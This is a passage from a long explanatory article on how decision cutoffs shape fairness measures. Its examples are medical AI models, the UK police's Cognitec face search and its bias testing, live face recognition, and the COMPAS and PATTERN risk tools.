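In the original example, people who score exactly 0.5 have the outcome half the time in either group, so both groups meet the same standard at the cutoff. The false positive rate averages over these borderline cases and everyone else, including people no plausible cutoff would flag.

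Suppose the police begin arresting people in A for minor offences, and 500 new defendants arrive with scores of 0.1. As the score predicts, 50 of them have the outcome. At a cutoff of 0.5, the court flags none of them. A's false positive rate falls from 51.1% (240 of 470) to 26.1% (240 of 920), and its false negative rate rises from 13.2% to 20.7%. The court treats every earlier defendant as before, and the only real change for A is 500 more arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar hypothetical, about drug enforcement that falls mainly on black people, to show that the false positive rate can be a misleading measure of a group's wellbeing.

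Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the point where the decision changes, and an infra-marginal statistic also depends on people far from that point. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. They therefore see the impossibility theorems mainly as conflicts between poor definitions of fairness rather than as a deep limit on fair prediction.

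Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument depends on accurate records of the outcome. If uneven policing inflates one group's recorded risk, the same cutoff corresponds to different levels of actual risk in different groups. They accept this, and note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent offences because these seem less affected by uneven policing.

Even when the data are sound, the infra-marginality argument has a limit. It seems right that unequal error rates do not by themselves show that a rule is biased, but they can still lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a flag raises a penalty from a minimum to a maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the size of the increase multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag in the example adds 30 days in jail, people in A who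 do not reoffend serve 15.3 extra days on average, and those in B serve 4.9.

Better prediction eases the conflict, which fits the exception for perfect prediction. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) shows that, at a given cutoff and within a margin of error, a more accurate classifier has less of an infra-marginality problem, both overall and within each group. The blurring experiment shows that the false positive rate can fall while accuracy gets worse, so that rate alone is not a reliable measure of progress.

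### Tests on real models

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* examines whether gaps between groups in chest X-ray classification come from how the models rank patients or from the cutoff. It combines nine publicly available image models with 13 findings, such as pneumonia, to make 117 classifiers, and tests each at two hospitals that record race. It resamples patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

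No racial difference in AUC was statistically significant at either hospital. At the shared cutoff, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the 117 classifiers at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, they differed significantly in 54, with a median of 6. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest recall, as expected if its scores were lower overall. The pattern held for 299 more classifiers, including some built on models trained on racially balanced data. The study is strong evidence that differences in ranking accuracy do not cause the gaps, but AUC and error rates alone cannot distinguish different base rates from miscalibration, since the first and last rows of the table above have identical AUCs.

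In *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a cutoff for a model that predicted infection, using records of 149,449 emergency visits. The model had an overall AUC of 0.93. They lowered the cutoff one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than doctors did in each of 19 groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The cutoff for all patients therefore depended on the last group to meet this condition. It was 28%, compared with the 42.3% at which half of primary care clinicians would treat, according to earlier research.

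At 28%, the model also wrongly diagnosed fewer people than doctors did in every group. This result is more informative than the one on missed infections, which was built into the method. However, the comparison is retrospective, and the researchers inferred doctors' diagnoses partly from their prescriptions. The model's accuracy varied less between groups than the doctors' did, but its diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive result in people with and without the infection, varied more. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, so neither difference is reliable.

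Fairness measures can disagree far more sharply as the cutoff moves. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) ran two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on a public set of photographs and measured the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups over a range of cutoffs. At high cutoffs, the gap in false positive rates approached zero, which is near-perfect fairness by that measure, while the gap in false negative rates approached one, the largest gap possible.

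The direction of this result is believable, since the running example also has a small false positive gap and a larger false negative gap at 0.9. The size is harder to believe. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. A false negative gap near one means that the system recognised almost everybody in one group and almost nobody in another, which a name's initial cannot explain. The paper's summary table also lists the false negative gap as low and stable, perhaps because it covers a narrower range of cutoffs. The study shows that measures can give opposite answers, but it provides no evidence about bias against any real group. Measuring error rates by sex, race or age would require demographic labels.

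The cutoff can also change how methods compare. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) examines medical imaging models trained to hide patients' demographic characteristics, and finds that the methods' relative results on equalized odds depend on the cutoff. It also notes that extreme cutoffs can shrink a gap by giving everyone the same label. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.1 flags everybody, so both groups' false positive rates are 100% and the gap is zero. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without each group's error rates. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) checks how sensitive the results of its fairness correction are to the cutoff.

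The choice of fairness measure matters even when researchers don't test a range of cutoffs. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested corrections on several datasets. For one model of student data, a correction for equalized odds cut the equalized-odds gap by 64%, while a correction for demographic parity cut the demographic-parity gap by 9%. For a model of data from MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, the cuts were 12% and 81%, respectively. A researcher who reported only one measure could have presented either case as a success or a failure.

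### Testing with and without a cutoff

Since the results depend so much on the cutoff, some researchers prefer measures that don't need one. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues for judging a score separately from the decisions made with it, by its calibration in each group and the quality of its ranking. The argument is strongest when a score only informs a person's judgment, because there may be no fixed cutoff to test. Such measures also help a vendor whose customers will choose different cutoffs.

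*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUC gap between groups as its main measure of disparity for this reason, but acknowledges the measure's limitations. The gap doesn't account for the clinical consequences of each type of error, so a change to a model could narrow the gap and appear fairer while shifting the model's errors towards missed disease. The gap can also shrink because the worst group improved or because the best group got worse, and its size doesn't distinguish the two.

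A ranking test such as AUC misses any shift that moves a whole group's scores up or down, because the order of people within the group stays the same. This is how all 117 chest X-ray classifiers could pass the ranking test for race while most produced unequal false alarm rates at one hospital. AUC also summarises every possible cutoff, including many that no deployer would use, so two groups can have equal AUCs but different error rates around the cutoff in use.

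Testing at the cutoff in use avoids these problems and measures the error rates people experience. But it cannot identify the cause of a gap, and the result no longer applies once somebody moves the cutoff. It can also rest on very few people, especially at high cutoffs, where the ratios between groups are largest and least reliable. In the running example, B's false positive rate at a cutoff of 0.9 comes from five false positives among 680 people. With two false positives, the ratio between the groups would have been about 11 instead of 4.3, and with seven it would have been 3.1.

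Calibration tests can also miss errors near the cutoff, since they usually summarise errors across the whole range of scores. When the cutoff is 0.5, an error between 0.1 and 0.2 changes nobody's treatment, while a small error around 0.5 can change many people's. The most useful check for a deployer is therefore whether the outcome occurs equally often in each group among people who score just above and just below the cutoff. This check would have caught the problem in the miscalibrated version of the example, which barely showed in either the AUC or the error rates. It needs enough people near the cutoff in every group, and it has to be run again at each new cutoff.

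## Face recognition: group error rates measured at each cutoff

A laboratory has tested the face search tool that British police share, measuring its error rates by group at five cutoffs. Internal police documents record what happened when the cutoff changed.

### How a face search works

Police use retrospective face recognition after an event to compare a still image of an unknown person, taken from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, with every photograph in a reference database. The shared tool searches about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND). The software scores each photograph for similarity to the image and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. Police can set the length of the list and a cutoff score below which candidates are excluded. Without a cutoff, every search returns a full list, even when the person is not in the database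 and every candidate is wrong.

Two rates measure the accuracy of these searches. The true positive identification rate, or recall, is the share of searches for people in the database that list the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that list anybody at all. A search that lists one wrong candidate counts the same as one that lists fifty. A false match may make a suspect of a stranger whose custody photograph looks similar, but it does not harm the person in the submitted image.

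Face recognition software computes a similarity score from two photographs, and a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that they show the same person. The software does not use any group's crime rate, so different reoffending rates, which Chouldechova used to explain the gap in COMPAS error rates, cannot explain a gap here. The possible causes are how the software scores different faces, how good the photographs are and how many similar-looking people the database holds.

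### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the PND's Cognitec software for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes 401 volunteers recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Researchers photographed them in custody style and with ordinary cameras and phones, and the volunteers also took selfies. The reference database held about 180,000 "filler" images, real custody photographs of about 116,000 other people, with about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and white). The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

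With no cutoff, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results when the laboratory applied a cutoff.

| Cutoff | False positives, Black women | False positives, white men | False positives, everyone | True matches found, everyone | True matches found, Black subjects | True matches found, Asian subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 97.9% |
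| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 1.6% | 13.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 8.4% | 32.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

At a cutoff of 0.70, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned at least one candidate 72% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 0.80 reduced this to 10% but lost eight true matches in every thousand. Raising it to 0.90 removed the remaining false positives but lost another 71 true matches in every thousand. At that cutoff, the software found 97.9% of Asian subjects but only 86.9% of Black subjects, and its rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%.

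When police search for a suspect, a missed match helps the person in the picture but harms the victim and hinders the police. Police also use the same search to identify people who are missing or dead, and in those cases a missed match can hurt the person in the picture.

The cutoff of 0.85 looks like a better compromise than the next cutoff above or below it. The false positive rate for Black women was 1.2%, an eighth of the rate at 0.80, and the system found nearly the same share of true matches for Black and white subjects (96.8% and 96.9%). These results apply only to the volunteers' photographs, which were much clearer than most CCTV stills.

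The gap and the ratio move in opposite directions here, as they did in the running example. Between cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.80, the gap in false positive rates between Black women and white men fell from 63 percentage points to 10. The ratio rose from 8.5 at 0.70 to 24 at 0.75. At 0.80 the ratio is undefined because white men had no false positives, but the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. The laboratory also counted the candidates on the lists and found that the relative imbalance between groups grew as the cutoff rose, although false matches became rarer for every group.

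Broad categories also hide much of the variation. At a cutoff of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects, but this combines 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men. Among Asian subjects, men had a higher rate than women, 5.3% against 3.0%, though chance could account for the difference. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

The laboratory treated a difference as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. It did not correct for running many tests, which raises the odds that at least one result is a fluke. The differences in false positives between white subjects and the others, and between Black women and Black men, would remain significant after a strict correction. The difference between men and women as a whole (p = 0.025) might not, and the finding that the software missed more Black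 than white subjects at a cutoff of 0.90 (p = 0.033) might not either. The exact false positive rate for Black women is also uncertain because the test included only 60 of them. The laboratory's standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 15% at a cutoff of 0.80.

### From the test to the real database

The table does not show the error rates that police get. The PND has about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike at the same cutoff. It also has a different mix of people. Among the arrests that the laboratory used for comparison, about 1% were of Black women and 69% were of white men, counting only the three ethnic groups in the test. If the PND had the same mix, it would hold about 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. A search for a white man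 would then cover over 400 times as many white men's faces as in the test, while a search for a Black woman would cover about six times as many Black women's faces. The gap in false positive rates between the two groups could therefore be much smaller in police use, or could even reverse.

The firmer result is that the software gives high scores to photographs of two different Black women more often than to photographs of two different white men. A Black woman whose picture is in the database is therefore more likely to be falsely matched when police search for another Black woman than a white man is when they search for another white man. How often these false matches happen depends on whom police search for.

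The laboratory made part of this adjustment itself by recalculating who would come first on the list if the people in the submitted images matched the arrest figures and none of them was in the database. With no cutoff, 4% of first candidates were Black women and 47% were white men. With a cutoff of 0.70, the figures were 9% and 29%, but only 13% of searches returned anybody. Per thousand searches, the cutoff therefore reduced the number listing a Black woman first from about 40 to 12 and the number listing a white man first from about 470 to 38, a much larger proportional reduction for white men.

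The choice of whom to search for had an even larger effect. With the cutoff still at 0.70 but equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of first candidates instead of 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of submitted images can matter more for fairness than the bias in the software.

### What officials already knew

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. With the same cutoff for everyone, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons, though the size of the gap varied widely between developers.

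Better software has not eliminated the differences between groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the Federation of American Scientists on the system ranked best as of March 2025, probably in NIST's continuing tests. For every false positive among Eastern European men between 35 and 50, that system produced 358 among West African women over 65. Two very small rates at a strict cutoff can produce a ratio this large, so it is hard to judge without the rates themselves.

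The Home Office updated the PND's search algorithm in 2021, and in tests the next year it reported seven times as many correct matches. It also found that "false positives were higher in women than men", as Wilding and Boffey reported.

### The cutoff goes up and comes down

The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023. Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) reproduces a written answer by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones that gives the later dates. The laboratory shared draft findings of possible bias with the department in March 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October for publication.

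Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, after the draft was written but before ministers were briefed. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces, then ordered a higher cutoff, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council restored the old cutoff the following month. In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the council acknowledged that the higher cutoff "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, but reported that forces said "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

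The forces have a reasonable argument that the cutoff may need adjusting for each use. CCTV stills are often blurred or badly lit, and the laboratory warns that scores change with image quality. A setting that loses 8% of true matches among clear photographs of volunteers could lose far more among pictures from a shop camera, and any of those lost matches might have solved a crime.

But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many true matches the forces lost, because potential matches include false ones. If the volunteers' photographs were typical of police images and the council raised the cutoff to 0.90, where the test found 92% of true matches and produced no false ones, a return rate of 14% would mean that about 15% of searches were for people in the database. The old cutoff would then have listed the wrong people in nearly half of the other searches. If CCTV stills instead score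 much lower than the volunteers' photographs, many of the lost matches were correct. Settling this would require counts of confirmed identifications before and after the change, which appear neither in the documents that Wilding and Boffey quote nor in the Home Office's public summary.

Scottish figures suggest that useful results may be rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that about 2% of 4,006 searches, across two databases, gave a positive match or a lead. The review attributes this partly to poor images in Police Scotland's own records, so the rate for English forces may be higher. But it would have to be far higher for most of the lists behind the 56% figure to contain the right person.

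In defence of the system, the Home Office said its priority was protecting the public and that trained officers carefully review every result before anyone takes further action. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police time as well as harming the people matched. The waste of police time deserved more attention than it got, because officers must examine every extra name a low cutoff produces.

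Other critics objected to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office received the draft findings. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" because the ICO had been meeting regularly with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards" (APCC (2025)). William Webster, the government's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, asked that regulators receive such research promptly.

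### Which cutoff the police use

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current setting, so it can only be inferred from published evidence. According to the Home Office, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, provided the person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, this rate is 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75, so the setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. The laboratory also said it would choose cutoffs for its significance tests from within the operational range, and it chose 0.80 to compare false positives.

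If that inference is right, the police setting is in the part of the table where the false positive rate for Black women starts at about 10% and rises steeply. The Home Office's statement that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances" does not convey error rates this high.

The stricter cutoff appears not to have been restored. CaraComp, summarising an official inspection published in November 2026, reports 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That rate is well above the 56% the council recorded before it raised the cutoff. The search count is close to the Home Office's figure of 25,000 PND searches a month, though it may include searches of forces' own databases.

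### Does human review remove the bias?

The main defence of a low cutoff is that people make the decisions, not the software. A trained user compares the faces and passes on only the matches that look right, and an investigating officer then checks them again and looks for other evidence. The Home Office says these safeguards existed before the test and that police have since reissued the guidance. On this view, a low cutoff takes up some of officers' time, but nobody loses their liberty because of it.

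The laboratory did not test this claim, because its study left out the officers' review. Good review would reduce the harm, but it would not close the relative gap unless reviewers were better at rejecting wrong matches for the groups that receive more of them. If reviewers caught 95% of wrong lists in every group at a cutoff of 0.80, 495 wrong lists would still get through in 100,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, compared with about 5 in the same number of searches for white women. Reviewing is also hard, because the software has picked the closest lookalikes out of millions of faces.

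The government asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that some officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without making enough checks. They also found that forces did not always record their searches, that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp has a commercial interest in careful face comparison, but it quotes the inspectorate directly on officers' reliance on matches.

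An ICO audit reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that forces met the standards in some areas but that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". The regulator asked for clearer senior accountability, better training, and better records of whose images police hold and where they came from.

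These findings weaken the best evidence that human review works, which is that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches up to November 2025. They do not show that review usually fails. But if officers do not always log a search, nobody can reliably trace an arrest or an interview back to it. The absence of reported arrests also doesn't cover people whom police questioned and then let go, and nobody knows how many there were. A deployer that relies on human review to justify a low cutoff needs to measure how often reviewers reject wrong matches in each group. The British police have published no such figure.

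### The replacement software

In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec responded that the police were running version 5.5 of its software on the PND, that the current version was 5.9, and that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced bias. The laboratory's test did not cover the newer version.

The Home Office says it chose a different supplier, Idemia, through an open competition that took the performance of bidders' algorithms into account. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's algorithm for a new national face matching service. The Home Office says police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation". As with the old software, that claim depends on the setting, and forces that want more leads will have the same reason to ask for a lower one.

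The department planned an operational test for early 2026 and expected the software to go live that year. An MP asked in March 2026 when forces would get it, and Jones answered by pointing to the HMICFRS inspection, according to Parallel Parliament. It is unclear whether Idemia's algorithm has since replaced Cognitec's.

### Live face recognition

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of people police are looking for. A false match can lead officers to stop a passer-by on the spot. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says police held him for 30 minutes after a camera wrongly matched him, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court.

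In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published a test of NeoFace, the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The test used the same set of volunteers at each cutoff. At 0.60, it found no statistically significant differences in false positives between groups. At 0.58 and below, Black subjects had significantly more false positives.

The lack of a significant difference at 0.60 is also weak evidence that no gap exists. As a cutoff rises, false positives become too rare for a test with 401 volunteers to distinguish a real gap from chance. In the Cognitec test at 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white women had none, yet the laboratory judged the differences too small to be significant. Researchers need more volunteers or records from a great many deployments to find out whether a gap remains at a strict cutoff.

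POST counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition in March 2026, and they do not all have the same margin of safety. A force using a cutoff of 0.60 is just above the level where the 2023 test found bias, while one using the recommended 0.64 is further above it. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official log from the port of Holyhead, records a cutoff of 0.64. Over three days and ten sailings, the system compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 and raised no alerts. With so few faces and no alerts, the results cannot show whether error rates would be similar across groups.

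Forces also differ in how they run live deployments. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster said he had seen these differences and hoped that planned legislation would bring consistent standards. The government had announced the legislation and a new oversight body two weeks earlier in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

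A single numerical cutoff would not be an adequate standard, because scores from different algorithms are not comparable. British police also have access to test results for live software from another company, Corsight. The laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and method as NeoFace, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. Each product needs its own cutoff and a test of its errors at that cutoff.

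## Risk categories in prisons, courts and child protection

A police face search needs only one cutoff, to decide whether a photograph joins the candidate list, but tools that score people for risk usually have several. Three cutoffs turn a score into four labels, such as minimum, low, medium and high, and a separate rule sets the consequence of each label. A cutoff affects the people scored only if the labels on either side of it lead to different treatment.

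Suppose a court in the running example calls scores of 0.1 and 0.3 low, 0.5 medium, and 0.7 and 0.9 high. If it detains only high-risk people, its false positive rates are 19.1% for group A and 5.1% for group B. If it detains medium-risk people too, the rates rise to 51.1% and 16.2%. The scores and labels are the same in both cases, so the error rates of a tool like this depend on which labels count as a flag.

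### COMPAS and the meaning of "high risk"

The dispute over COMPAS was partly about which scores to count as a flag. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica investigation (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), counted medium and high together, so a score of 5 or more was a flag. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants.

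Northpointe defended the tool on the ground that it was equally precise for the two races. ProPublica could defend its choice of cutoff by citing Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Chouldechova found a large gap between the races even when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, so the cutoff affected the size of the gap ProPublica reported more than its direction. Judges could give the labels whatever weight they liked, so no single cutoff was correct for an audit.

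### PATTERN's two scores and four scales

In the US federal prison system, a person's risk category has fixed consequences. Under the First Step Act of 2018, people in federal prison can earn time credits that move them sooner to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Their category on the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) determines how fast they earn credits and whether they can readily use them.

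PATTERN adds up points for items such as age, criminal history, conduct in prison and programmes completed. It gives each person a general score, for the risk of any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, and a violent score, for the risk of an arrest for violence. The general score excludes traffic offences other than drunk or drugged driving. Men and women have separate scales for both scores. If a person's two scores lead to different labels, the higher-risk label applies.

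Everyone whose offence does not disqualify them earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes. People labelled minimum or low risk earn five more days per 30, or about two extra months over a year, provided their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. Only people labelled medium or high risk must petition the warden to have their credits applied. The cutoff between low and medium is therefore the one that matters for credits.

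A 35-year-old man with five criminal history points (the federal count of past sentences), a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and no record of violence, escapes or misconduct scores 35 on the general scale. He gets 21 points for his age, 16 for his criminal history and −2 for his diploma. He would have been medium risk under cutoffs proposed in 2021, but is low risk under those in force since 2022. Completing one qualifying programme would lower his score by three points, and turning 41 would lower it by seven. A woman with the same record scores 28 on the women's scale and is low risk under both sets of cutoffs.

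*Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the scales and cutoffs differ by sex because risk factors do. As a result, a label means roughly the same risk for both sexes. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the tool on 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. Within three years, 31.4% of men and 33.7% of women labeled low risk had reoffended, as had 58.9% of men and 55.8% of women labeled medium risk. COMPAS uses one scale for both sexes, and its labels did not mean roughly the same risk for men and women.

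PATTERN's error rates differed between men and women even though it used separate scales for them. On the general scales, it placed 29% of the men who did not reoffend in the medium or high category, but only 11% of such women. Among those who did reoffend, it placed 30% of the men and 64% of the women below medium. Women reoffend less often than men (31.4% against 46.8%), so if a category represents the same risk for both sexes, a far smaller share of women will be rated medium or high.

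### Where the cutoffs came from

Outside consultants for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, found scoring and coding errors in the version of PATTERN that prisons were using, and in 2021 they rebuilt it as version 1.3. According to a December 2021 Department of Justice report, they chose the new cutoffs to match, as closely as they could, the share of people in each category that the Attorney General had approved for the earlier version.

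The consultants concluded that the multiples had apparently been chosen to produce the approved shares. The developers had described each cutoff as a multiple of the overall reoffending rate, with "high" beginning at about one and a half times that rate. But the multiples had changed between earlier versions while the share of people in each category stayed about the same. If the consultants were right, officials had in effect decided how many people to call low risk, and the statistical rule was fitted to that decision afterwards.

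In April 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland changed the cutoffs on the two general scales but not those on the violent scales. The new cutoffs took effect with version 1.3 that May. The "before" columns show the consultants' proposal for version 1.3, but prisons never used that proposal.

| Category | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | −22 to 5 | −27 to 10 | −27 to 7 |
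| Low | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 | 11 to 34 | 8 to 38 |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 | 35 to 51 | 39 to 52 |
| High | 45 to 109 | 55 to 109 | 52 to 102 | 53 to 102 |

The important cutoff, between low and medium, rose from 33 to 40 for men and from 35 to 39 for women. The minimum category became harder to reach, but since minimum and low bring the same credits, that should not have kept anyone in prison longer.

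The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gives three reasons for the change: to let more people earn credits, to reduce racial and ethnic disparities in the categories, and to keep protecting the public. Raising the cutoff serves the first two aims, and the third limits how high it can go. The report does not explain how officials weighed these aims in choosing 40 rather than, say, 38 or 42.

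### What the change did for each group

The department estimated the effect using data on people released in the 2016 and 2017 fiscal years. The share of men in the two lower categories on the general scale rose from 44.0% to 55.2%.

| Men | Minimum or low, before | Minimum or low, after | Points behind white men, before | Points behind white men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% | | |
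| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% | 24.0 | 22.1 |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% | 34.0 | 31.4 |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% | 14.3 ahead | 13.7 ahead |

Hispanic men almost caught up with white men in the share placed in the lower risk categories. For Black men, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The department stressed that their share in those categories grew by 36%, compared with 17% for white men, but the gap between the two groups narrowed by only two percentage points. The department also reports that the ratio of the white share to the Black share fell from 1.76 to 1.42, but its own percentages give 1.51 for the later ratio.

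The change excluded a smaller share of both Black and white men, but the relative gap between them widened. Before the change, 68.3% of Black men and 44.3% of white men were in the medium or high category, a ratio of 1.54. Afterwards the figures were 56.9% and 34.8%, a ratio of 1.64. Scanlan described this pattern for outcomes that become rarer. The change still seems to have reduced the tool's racial impact, because many more Black men became eligible and the gap in percentage points shrank.

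Women gained less because most already qualified. The share of women placed in the lower categories rose from 78.3% to 83.2%, and the gap between white and Black women narrowed from 5.1 to 4.3 percentage points.

These figures overstate how many people qualify, because they use the general scale alone. In the 2019 group, 52.0% of men were in the lower categories on the general scale, but only 47.5% were on both scales. Another 7.0% had a low enough violent score but too high a general one. The published tables give racial shares for each scale separately, so they don't show how the combined rule divides people by race.

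### The people on the margin

The department argued that the new cutoffs were consistent with public safety because men in the lower categories had an average reoffending rate of 28.1%. But the average for the whole group is a poor guide to the risk of the men the change added. The same calculation gives about 23% under the old cutoffs. For the average to rise to 28% when the group grew by a quarter, about 49% of the added men must have reoffended. That is close to the 48% rate for all men released in those years, so the new cutoffs label men of ordinary risk as "low".

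The decision may still be right. Reoffending here includes arrests that led to no conviction and returns to prison for breaking the conditions of release, and the violent scale still excludes anyone whose violent score is medium or high. A few extra months in a halfway house may also be a small risk in exchange for a larger incentive to join programmes. But the case for the new cutoff depends on that trade-off, and the department presented the average instead.

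### What the change left alone

The department said that new cutoffs would not directly correct "differential prediction". This term means that people from different groups with the same score reoffend at different rates. Here, a tool overpredicts for a group if its members reoffend less often than white people with the same score. The National Institute of Justice treats differential prediction as its leading concern about PATTERN and distinguishes it from "differential impact", a difference in how many people from each group get each label.

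The institute's 2024 review applied the new cutoffs to people released in the 2019 fiscal year. The next table shows its results for men on the general scale. The reoffending rates for the two middle categories are calculated from the review's counts.

| Men | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffended, low category | Reoffended, medium category | Reoffending compared with white men at the same score |
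|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 37% | 32.3% | 63.1% | |
| Black | 41% | 23% | 29.7% | 55.3% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 23% | 39% | 30.8% | 58.0% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 41% | 25% | 56.0% | 77.9% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 12% | 37% | 19.6% | 53.3% | 9.3 points lower |

Being flagged here means being labelled medium or high risk, which is a burden. Among men who did not reoffend within three years, 41% of Black men and 19% of white men would have missed out on the extra credits because of their general score. Part of that gap would exist even with a perfectly calibrated score, because 50.0% of all the Black men and 43.2% of all the white men reoffended. The last column shows the part that the difference in reoffending rates cannot explain.

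The general scale overstates risk most clearly for Black women. They reoffended less often than white women (26.6% against 34.2%), yet the scale put slightly more of them in the medium and high categories (21.0% against 19.6%). Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score, and Hispanic women were 4.4 points less likely. Asian women were 9.9 points less likely, but there were only 96 of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

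The overprediction for Black men is also growing. It was 2 to 3 points among men released in 2016 and 2017, and 6.6 points among those released in 2019. The tool still ranks people well within every large group, with an AUC of 0.753 for Black men and 0.799 for white men, so the problem is mostly the level of risk assigned to a given score.

No single cutoff can fix this, since any score the Attorney General picks will correspond to a different risk in each group. Correcting the scores would need race-specific adjustments, which raise legal questions, and would not help every minority. Native American men labelled low risk reoffended slightly more often than Black men labelled medium risk (56.0% against 55.3%), so accurate scores would move many Native American men into a higher-risk category. The violent scale errs in the other direction for Black men, who were 4.9 points more likely to be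 arrested for violence than white men with the same violent score. Correcting both scales would therefore let fewer Black men pass the violent test and more pass the other.

### Critics and defenders

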